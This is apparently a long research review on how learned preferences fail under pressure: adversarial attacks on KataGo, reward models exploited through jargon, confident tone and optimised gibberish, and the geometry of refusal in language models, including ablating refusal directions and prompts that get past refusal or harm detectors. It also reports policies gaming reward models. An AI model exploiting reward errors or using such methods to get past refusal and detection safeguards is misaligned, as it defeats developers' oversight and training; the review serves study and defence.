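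### What competence guarantees

KataGo's skill at Go shows that its estimate of who is winning is accurate in the positions that decide ordinary games between strong players, since it would otherwise lose those games. The estimate can still be wrong in positions that strong players seldom reach. KataGo's confidence gives no useful warning of such errors, because it was almost certain of victory in games it was about to lose. Although people had used the program heavily since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before they did.

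Searching further ahead makes KataGo lose less often, but it still loses most games to the original attacker. It lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it may have to reach the capture itself to expose the error.

It is less clear whether KataGo lacks the concept of a ring or fails to use it. Tseng and colleagues say that such programs fail to represent rings, which amateurs learn easily. But Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either closed the ring or left it open, and found clear differences in a few groups of activations in one layer. Adversarial training changed those activations in much the same way as opening the ring did. So some activations in the network respond to a closed ring, though they could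 be part of the faulty judgement rather than a representation that a better judgement could use.

KataGo's losses do not show that it had the wrong goal. It was trained to win, but it misjudged whether it was winning. The injury classifier likewise let some injuries through because it did not understand the text. Redwood Research therefore proposed studying harms that a model can cause only through skill, such as breaking into a computer system. A model capable enough to cause such harm should also be able to recognise it, and then only has to refrain. This is a reason for optimism about some of the worst cases, but the reasoning does not cover a model that has good goals and relies on an estimate like KataGo's, which can be badly wrong in situations that someone else has chosen.

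## Reward models searched for high scores

KataGo misjudged positions that an opponent had steered it into. A reward model makes a similar estimate when it predicts how much people would like an answer. It is the most explicit learned preference in current training, since it outputs that preference as a number. Developers use this number to train a chatbot, and the training rewards any answer that scores highly, even by mistake. Training therefore searches for the reward model's errors even when nobody is attacking it.

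### From choices to scores

Developers ask people which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. They then take a language model, replace its usual output with a single number, and train it to score the preferred answers higher. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

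Here x is the prompt and R(x, y) is the score of answer y. Writing y_w for the preferred answer in each comparison and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))]

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, it gives that preference a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on answers that appear in the comparisons, so no comparison corrects the scores the model assigns to every other string of text.

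Researchers call the language model that they train against these scores the policy. It usually learns to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy produces answers that the starting model would rarely have given.

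A simpler way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when the score rises, true quality rises on average by only a fraction of that amount:

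Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

In practice, selecting harder for high scores eventually makes the answers worse. This would not happen if quality and error varied equally, because half of any gain in score would then be a real gain in quality. Harder selection would still improve the answers, but by less than the rise in score.

### The peak in true reward

To measure this decline without paying for large numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and used the large one to measure "true" reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, true reward under best-of-n sampling followed

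R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. True reward peaks where α − 2βd = 0, which gives d = 2.5 and a reward of 1.25. The KL divergence there is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. True reward falls back to zero at d = 5, where the chosen answers are no better on average than the model's first answer. Sampling that far would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n is fairly safe in practice. Reinforcement learning can go further because each update builds on the last. Its true reward follows a different curve, d(α − β log d), and it needs much more KL divergence for the same gain, so distances under the two methods are not comparable.

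Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that omit the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

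More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. If data are the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this quantity by only about 40%. In an experiment over that range, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest reward model, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. Growth in proportion to log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

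The ideal reward model described in the proof would score each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer would get an average score if the comparisons gave no information about it. Answers optimised against such a model would, on average, be as good as their scores. A neural network doesn't default to average scores for unfamiliar answers, and can give an extremely high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data.

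### Jargon, length and confidence

Policies can exploit some of the errors that reward models make on ordinary, readable answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more like lists, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. It then compared the choices that four reward models and people made between pairs of answers. Averaged over the five properties, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and the rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

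Jargon shows how such an error can arise. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, so jargon weakly predicted the label. But adding jargon to an answer on purpose breaks its connection with quality. Jargon is therefore a useful non-robust feature, like the texture numbers in the earlier example.

A confident tone also seems to raise scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence ratings to identical answers. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the versions with higher ratings, even when people had originally rejected the answer.

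Bharadwaj's group tried to correct the reward models by training them on new comparisons. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, such as jargon or flattery, added the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected them.

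Removing one cue can also make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model and added a penalty for length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score poorly. Brevity itself could also explain some of the lost accuracy, since a policy pushed to be short may leave out useful steps.

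The shape and texture classifier would behave similarly, since removing one of its 400 texture numbers would leave an attacker 399 others. A test on a fixed set of answers could easily miss the shift, because it does not include the answers the policy later produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on such a set can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the policy's answers.

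### Training a policy to find the errors

Instead of waiting for ordinary training to exploit a reward model, developers can search for its errors directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. For a target model R₁ and a second model R₂, the policy maximises

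R₁(x, y) − k · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

where T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The researchers set the weight k between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than an even higher score from the target. Without this weighting, the policy might find good answers whose exact merit the two models merely disagree about.

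The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. They counted an attack as a success if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they also trained a policy to maximize each reward model's score alone, for three times the training length that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Attack success, human judges | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Attack success, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary overoptimisation, human judges |
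|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from only 50 answers per method, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. The attacks hardly transferred between targets, partly because the method looks for answers on which two reward models disagree and so misses errors they share.

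The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training comparisons, each as the rejected alternative to an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They attacked the new model in the same way and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the resulting reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that developers could train for longer before the answers got worse. The whole procedure took 672 hours on a single A100 processor, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

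This is a better result than the Go programs achieved, because each round used a newly trained attacker and the last one failed. But the attackers all used the same method. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial answers made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the answers' lack of variety. They also acknowledge that their method can miss a bad answer if every reward model scores it highly.

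### High scores for gibberish

A policy that starts as a fluent chatbot mostly tries fluent answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* by scrambling the policy's vocabulary. A fixed rule replaced each word piece the policy produced with a different one, so fluent sentences became nonsense before the reward model scored them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy to raise the score of the nonsense. The attack needed only the reward model's scores, not access to its parameters.

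In one version, the researchers shuffled the vocabulary at random. In the other, they took the policy's numerical codes for word pieces and looked them up in a different model's vocabulary. They tested both versions on two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text scored | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
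|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random word pieces | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 14.81 |
| Attack with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 16.86 |

Against the Llama-based model, all 800 answers from the shuffled version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other three combinations, 92.9% to 97.9% of answers did. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack responded with a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages. This scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

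The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. Lamparth's group used the same model, so both a policy using a confident tone and an attacker using nonsense could exploit the same learned preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on the gibberish, but they did not test any defence. Bukharin's method might help, but its attackers wrote mostly readable text, and the Go experiments give reason to doubt that protection against one kind of attack extends to another.

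### A misleading cue or an undetermined score

Jargon fits the features reading, and length and a confident tone probably do too. Gibberish fits it poorly, because people would hardly ever have chosen gibberish over a real answer, so nothing in the comparisons would train a reward model to score it highly. More probably, the comparisons leave its score undetermined. Random word pieces scored low, so these reward models do not favour everything unfamiliar. Their scores for nonsense seem to be mostly low, with rare, very high peaks that a search can find but random sampling almost never would.

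The gibberish may still combine many faint cues, each with some connection to good answers. Meaningless-looking changes to photographs turned out to contain such patterns. But many small cues should raise the score more steadily than it rose here. When Zhang and colleagues cut short the responses written in another model's vocabulary, the Llama-based model scored them at about 7 after 1,792 word pieces and above 30 at the full 2,048. A better test would be to train several reward models on the same comparisons and see whether gibberish made for one also scores highly on the others. If it does, the models have probably learned the same cues.

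The two errors need different remedies. To correct a misleading cue, developers need comparisons in which the answer with the cue is not the better one. People have to judge these comparisons carefully, because a longer or more confident answer is sometimes better. Otherwise the correction can go too far, as it did with lists and flattery.

An undetermined score is easier to correct, because almost any sensible label will do. Gibberish is clearly worse than a real answer, and Bukharin's group could label their adversarial answers automatically. The difficulty is covering enough of the nonsense that a search might find.

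Comparing several reward models also helps with errors of this kind. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that 25 reward models performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if they had started from different pretraining runs. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of adversarial answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a useful warning mainly far from the training data. This may explain why, in *Helping or Herding?*, combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not end it.

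### What a KL penalty prevents

Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty for their attack. It is largely true that a policy would never get near the gibberish with the penalty on, which bears on the dispute over whether reward models need to be robust at all.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for strings of up to 133 tokens that a reward model scored highly. One chatbot's log-probability of producing the highest-scoring string was about −1,340. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chatbot would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from it, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, best-of-n sampling could choose from about 1.7 million ordinary answers.

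The gibberish in Zhang's study scored much higher, but it was also longer. At the same rate of about 10 per word piece, a response of 2,048 pieces would have a KL divergence of roughly 20,000. With λ = 0.02, for illustration, the penalty would be about 400 points, while the best attack gained 26 points over GPT-5's answers. Much of the gibberish is repetitive, which makes it easier for a language model to predict and so lowers the divergence. But even if the divergence were a tenth as large, the penalty would exceed the gain.

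The penalty does much less to discourage misleading cues, because the starting model often gives answers that contain them. Suppose one in ten of its answers is overconfident. A policy that gives only such answers has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, and incurs a penalty of 0.05 points at the same λ. Lamparth's group used a KL penalty throughout, and their policy still became more confident and less accurate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from the starting model but did not produce better answers at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

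Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can achieve arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty weakens, if the reward model's errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough. If extreme errors are too common, a policy can earn an enormous score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. Extreme errors appeared to be rare enough in the open reward models they tested, but Kwa and colleagues think that errors are not independent of quality in practice. For example, if a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it overrates, even if its errors average zero at every level of quality.

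How far a policy can safely move also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of that number. By that rule, 500 times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by only about 6.2, which is enough for the policy to add a fairly common cue but far too little for it to produce a page of gibberish.

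A KL penalty only restrains the policy that developers train with it. Developers also use reward models to select training data and to moderate a chatbot's answers. In those uses, someone else may have written the text, and the penalty does not stop an attacker from submitting gibberish.

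## Refusal in language models

Researchers have studied refusal closely, partly because it is easy to recognise in text. Unlike a reward model, which outputs its preference as a number, a chatbot that declines to help someone build a bomb outputs only words, so researchers have to examine its activations to learn how it represents the decision. Many of them conclude that safety training changes a model only superficially, which would be a bad sign for the robustness of learned values in general.

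### A direction from two averages

Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction by the subtraction already described for harmfulness, using harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. With h as the activations at a fixed layer and position in the prompt, the direction is

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

Subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful prompts gives a direction in activation space. The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, and the averaging removes most of the random variation within each set. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in the open models it tested depended largely on one such direction, although these models have thousands of dimensions. *Refusal Reads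 Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) draws the usual conclusion, that safety training adds a shallow control to a model that understands much more.

The difference between two averages is always a single vector, even when several mechanisms produce the behaviour. As the earlier example of length showed, that vector may also include other differences between the two sets. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing a refusal direction computed this way also lowered models' scores on a test of truthful answers. Removing a direction they had found by optimisation lowered the scores 40% less on average, so the first direction had contained something besides refusal.

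However, the difference is not only in wording. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) matched harmful and harmless requests for length and sentence structure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier given only such surface features scored 0.54, while one given a model's activations scored 0.99.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cone-shaped regions of directions that control refusal. Any mixture of a cone's perpendicular basis directions, in non-negative proportions, also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although some mixtures in the larger cones had little effect.

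Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore called two directions independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this standard, though each new one tended to affect refusal less than the one before.

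These directions behave like terms in a sum that has to pass a threshold. If they were back-ups for one another, removing one would leave refusal intact. Suppose a dangerous request contributes 3, 2 and 1 along three directions, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 4.5. Losing either the 3 or the 2 stops the refusal, while losing the 1 does not. So a mechanism with several directions can have several weak points. The directions may also be less distinct than they look, because every search was optimised towards the same target answers. Hewitt's experiments also showed that optimisation can find vectors that a model may not use on ordinary text.

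In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. In others, the request was incomplete, had no definite answer, needed an ability the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. The researchers estimated a direction for each kind by averaging. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, though a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Random directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so most of the 11 overlap substantially. Some of that overlap arises because the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless requests when calculating most of the directions.

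Two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so removing one leaves the other with about 87% of its length. Consistent with this, when Joad's group removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests they should decline for other reasons. A direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal affected refusal much more broadly, so the kinds must also have something in common. Sparse autoencoders pointed to the same structure. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many specialised ones went with a particular topic or style, such as legal disclaimers.

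Pushing the models along any of the 11 directions made them refuse more, whether or not the request was harmful. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 92% of harmless ones. Differences between directions would be hard to see when refusal rates are this high, but the researchers report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed in the wording they produced. For example, one led to statements about not being human, and another to brief expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that weakening parts of the refusal direction in Gemma often turned a formal refusal into a change of subject. A researcher who counts only stock refusal phrases would wrongly record this as compliance.

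The common component extends across languages and types of model. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang et al. (2025) found that a direction estimated in one language also works in the other languages for which a model has had safety training. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated one model's activation space onto another's and found that the refusal direction carried over, even between models that process text in quite different ways. Different models may therefore share weaknesses, as separately trained image networks often do.

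### Registering harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues argue that the refusal direction represents the act of declining a request, and that models encode the request's harmfulness separately. Their main evidence is the test described earlier, in which only the harmfulness direction reliably changed a model's answer about possible harm from "No" to "Certainly".

The result is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction only made the model more likely to decline, the model would not answer "Certainly", so the direction must encode something else. But "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a natural word for a refusal, so the refusal direction may have left the model's judgement unchanged, or it may have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of that judgement. A reader of the researchers' online summary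 objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes a signal to output words of refusal, and that without the forced choice the model may ignore the question and decline, or may still answer something like "No".

Other evidence for the separation does not depend on this test. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. When they retrained models to accept harmful requests, the internal harm signal hardly changed. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer proceeds. The signal was much easier to read after the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn than at the words the model was writing. A monitor reading the wrong position could therefore miss information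 about harm that is present in the model.

A signal that researchers can easily read from a model may not control its behavior. Bosco and Srinivasan found that amplifying the direction that best detected harm did not control refusal, although amplifying the difference-in-means direction did.

Reblitz-Richardson investigated what refusal depends on by copying larger and larger parts of the moral representation in OLMo-3, an open model, from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. The model's moral judgements changed more as the copied part grew, but refusal changed no more than when only a single harm direction was copied. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral representation. If this is right, OLMo-3 might help with something it would call wrong if asked, provided that the request did not register as harmful. Other models seem to differ. Llama's refusals depended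 on broader moral content, and the written reasoning of GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, could lead it to refuse or to comply.

### Refusals that open with the same words

Repetitive training data may explain why refusal is so concentrated. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

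The researchers then tested the base models, the versions from before safety training, and started each answer with one of five refusal phrases. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes only the opening of an answer.

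To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues followed harmful answers piece by piece and compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's:

Dₖ = KL(π_chat(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎))

Here x is the request and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so most of the change was in how answers begin.

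Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples. People who write model answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for training to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument. Because the later words of an answer tend to follow from the earlier ones, the training gradient is concentrated at the start, and repeated updates leave later predictions close to the base model's. As with the texture numbers in the earlier image example, the model has learned something that works on its training data.

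The same repetition may also explain why so much of refusal lies along one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied an OLMo model with one billion parameters. Consider the gradient of the loss on the first word piece of a refusal, taken with respect to the last layer's activations:

g = −w_r + Wp

Each word piece has its own vector. The vector for the correct first piece is w_r, and Wp is the average of all the vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions p. Training moves the activations against the gradient, towards w_r and away from Wp. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", every refusal example pushes the activations towards the vector for "I".

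Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank, which is the vectors' total squared length divided by the part that lies along the single most important direction. It equals 1 if they all point the same way and 10 if they spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions. For the first words of a set of refusals, treating each word as its own dimension, this reduces to

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common word)

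The measure equals 1 when all openings are identical and 16 when 16 openings are equally common. The model's activations for refused requests had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 across 60 requests, close to the stable ranks of the changes that training on refusals produced.

To test the explanation, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. Among versions that refused at about the same rate, more varied openings spread the activations over more directions and made refusal less dependent on any one of them.

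This is good evidence that wording can shape the geometry, but it comes from one small model that had already learned to refuse other requests. The analysis covers only the first word of each refusal and leaves out reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests caution about treating a single direction as a sign of shallow values. Developers could make refusal look more robust on this measure by varying its wording, without improving how well the model represents harm.

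Safety training can also change the later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, which increased the change at later positions and often made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples. Between positions 20 and 100, its method reduced the probability of unsafe words more than standard training did, scoring an average of 9.0 against 3.3 on the study's measure. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, and found that they differed greatly from the base model throughout answers to safety-related requests but little on general ones. The concentration of changes in an answer's first words is therefore a result of particular training methods, and the original measurements come from older models. The newer figures still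 measure how much a model's output has changed, and a model could learn to resist at every position without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Removable behaviours and fragile values

Removing a direction from a model's activations is very different from finding an adversarial example. An attacker who sends text to a chatbot can reach only the activations that some text produces, while a researcher who edits the model can produce any activations. The two may have little to do with each other. For example, the last layer of an image classifier usually scores each label along a direction. If someone removed the "panda" direction from the activations, "panda" would get the same score for every picture, and the network could no longer recognise pandas. This would happen in an adversarially trained network as well as an ordinary one, so it would not show how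 well either resists adversarial examples.

Other behaviours may be as easy to remove as refusal. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Researchers have also steered models' topic and sentiment with single vectors. Steering shows that a direction can change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it. But if most behaviours were equally easy to remove, the result for refusal would reflect how language models work, and we could learn little from it about safety training.

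To settle this, researchers would have to estimate directions for a range of behaviours in the same way, remove each one, and compare how much of the behaviour remains and what else changes. The range would need to include some behaviours learned before safety training and some unrelated to safety. In a partial version of this comparison, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. Refusal fell from 25% to zero on the requests tested, while the model's score for moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). Refusal can therefore be removed without removing moral judgement, but the study did not test whether moral judgement is harder to remove.

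The same study found that the model's representation of moral judgement formed during pretraining, the first stage of training on ordinary text. Safety training rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757 with its earlier position, and then left it almost unchanged. By contrast, the refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, about twice what the study's control would produce. Reblitz-Richardson compares this figure with 0.999, the similarity that the moral representation reached within pretraining. Comparing it with 0.757 is fairer, because both figures measure the change from base model to chat model, and the gap is still large. However, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse a good deal, which suggests that safety training may partly strengthen something already there.

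Some evidence links these internal directions to the text a model receives. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text optimised for the purpose can make a model express one of their independent directions less strongly. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts that get past a model's refusal lower its refusal signal but leave its harm signal high. An input can therefore break the link from harm to refusal, as editing can. Because the model still represents the harm in these cases, they are weak evidence that its concept of harm is fragile.

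### A thin link or a badly drawn concept

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it because that representation is too weakly connected to refusal. Or it may fail to represent the request as harmful because its learned concept of harm wrongly excludes such requests. The user may receive the same answer in both cases.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports both failures in a study of three models and 18 languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, a simple classifier could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations, even where refusal had become unreliable. In some of the languages with the least data, the classifier's accuracy approached chance in the later layers. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each language, so the classifiers for the first group may have relied on a difference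 that the models do not use. Even so, the contrast suggests that the same model can represent harmfulness well but connect it only weakly to refusal in one language, and represent harmfulness poorly in another.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried to repair the link. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers but nearly perpendicular in late ones, so a signal along one could leave the other unchanged. Their method trains the model to activate both directions on harmful requests. With p_harm and p_ref as the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, it adds a loss of

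max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that each similarity should reach. On harmless requests, a matching term penalises any positive similarity. Further terms apply the same idea while the model writes its answer, because the harm signal sometimes appears only then.

The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen. The models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests, and on one of the two tests they refused fewer. This is much better than making a model refuse more requests of every kind, and it suggests that a large share of the original failures came from the link.

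The method helped far less with requests disguised so that the models barely represented them as harmful. The attack success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% for Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% for Qwen. Chua and colleagues say that training had almost no signal to strengthen on these requests because the activations were nearly perpendicular to both directions. That explanation is doubtful, since the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest when two vectors are perpendicular. More likely, the training requests included too few disguised in this way. Chua and colleagues recommend adding such examples when estimating the directions.

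A model with an inaccurate concept of harm needs examples that teach it which unfamiliar requests are harmful. Ordinary preference training, which is not confined to the two directions, lowered the success rate of the disguised requests to 15.7% for Llama but only to 39.7% for Qwen. It also made Llama refuse 48.8% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 10.9%. Teaching a model to recognize more harmful requests without making it refuse too many harmless ones is evidently harder than strengthening a link.

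When a model still represents harm accurately, developers may not need to retrain it. They can detect harm from its activations and block the answer. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from Qwen2's activations correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model made to classify harmful content. Bosco and Srinivasan found that returning a fixed refusal whenever a detector detects harm worked as well as strengthening the refusal direction.

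An attacker then has to fool such a detector as well. When Bosco and Srinivasan tested their defence against 100 prompts optimised to get past it, the detector in one model, Falcon-Mamba, flagged them all. The same kind of search weakened the detector in a transformer, the design that most chatbots use. Chua and colleagues did not test their method against attackers who knew how it worked, and they leave open what to do when a prompt keeps the model from recognising the harm in both the request and its own answer. That case is closest to the altered panda, because the model itself would no longer distinguish harmful from harmless.

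## Values learned from choices and from written principles

Refusing a request is a single decision that a reader can usually identify from the model's answer. Developers also want models to be honest, fair and considerate in situations that no list of forbidden requests covers. They train models on choices that reflect these values, or on written principles and examples of someone following them. Either way, the examples fit more than one rule, and a model may learn one its developers didn't intend.

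### Choices that fit two rules

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices could conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. These conclusions would lead to different recommendations if the choice were between a cardiologist who explains treatments and a family doctor who doesn't.

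Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They listed 11 "deep" values, such as justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, and 20 pairs of "shallow" preferences, such as formal or informal address. In one item, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. The chosen tool always tries to avoid harming people and adapts to its user. The rejected tool always corrects its past errors and never adapts. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 such choices in its prompt, then predicts whether the same user would pick a tool that tries to avoid harm but never adapts or one that corrects its past errors and adapts.

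Write v₁ and s₁ for the value and the surface feature of the option the user kept choosing, and v₂ and s₂ for those of the rejected one. The examples all show (v₁, s₁) beating (v₂, s₂), and the test offers (v₁, s₂) against (v₂, s₁). The deep value generalisation rate is

DVGR = (test questions on which the model picks (v₁, s₂)) / (all test questions)

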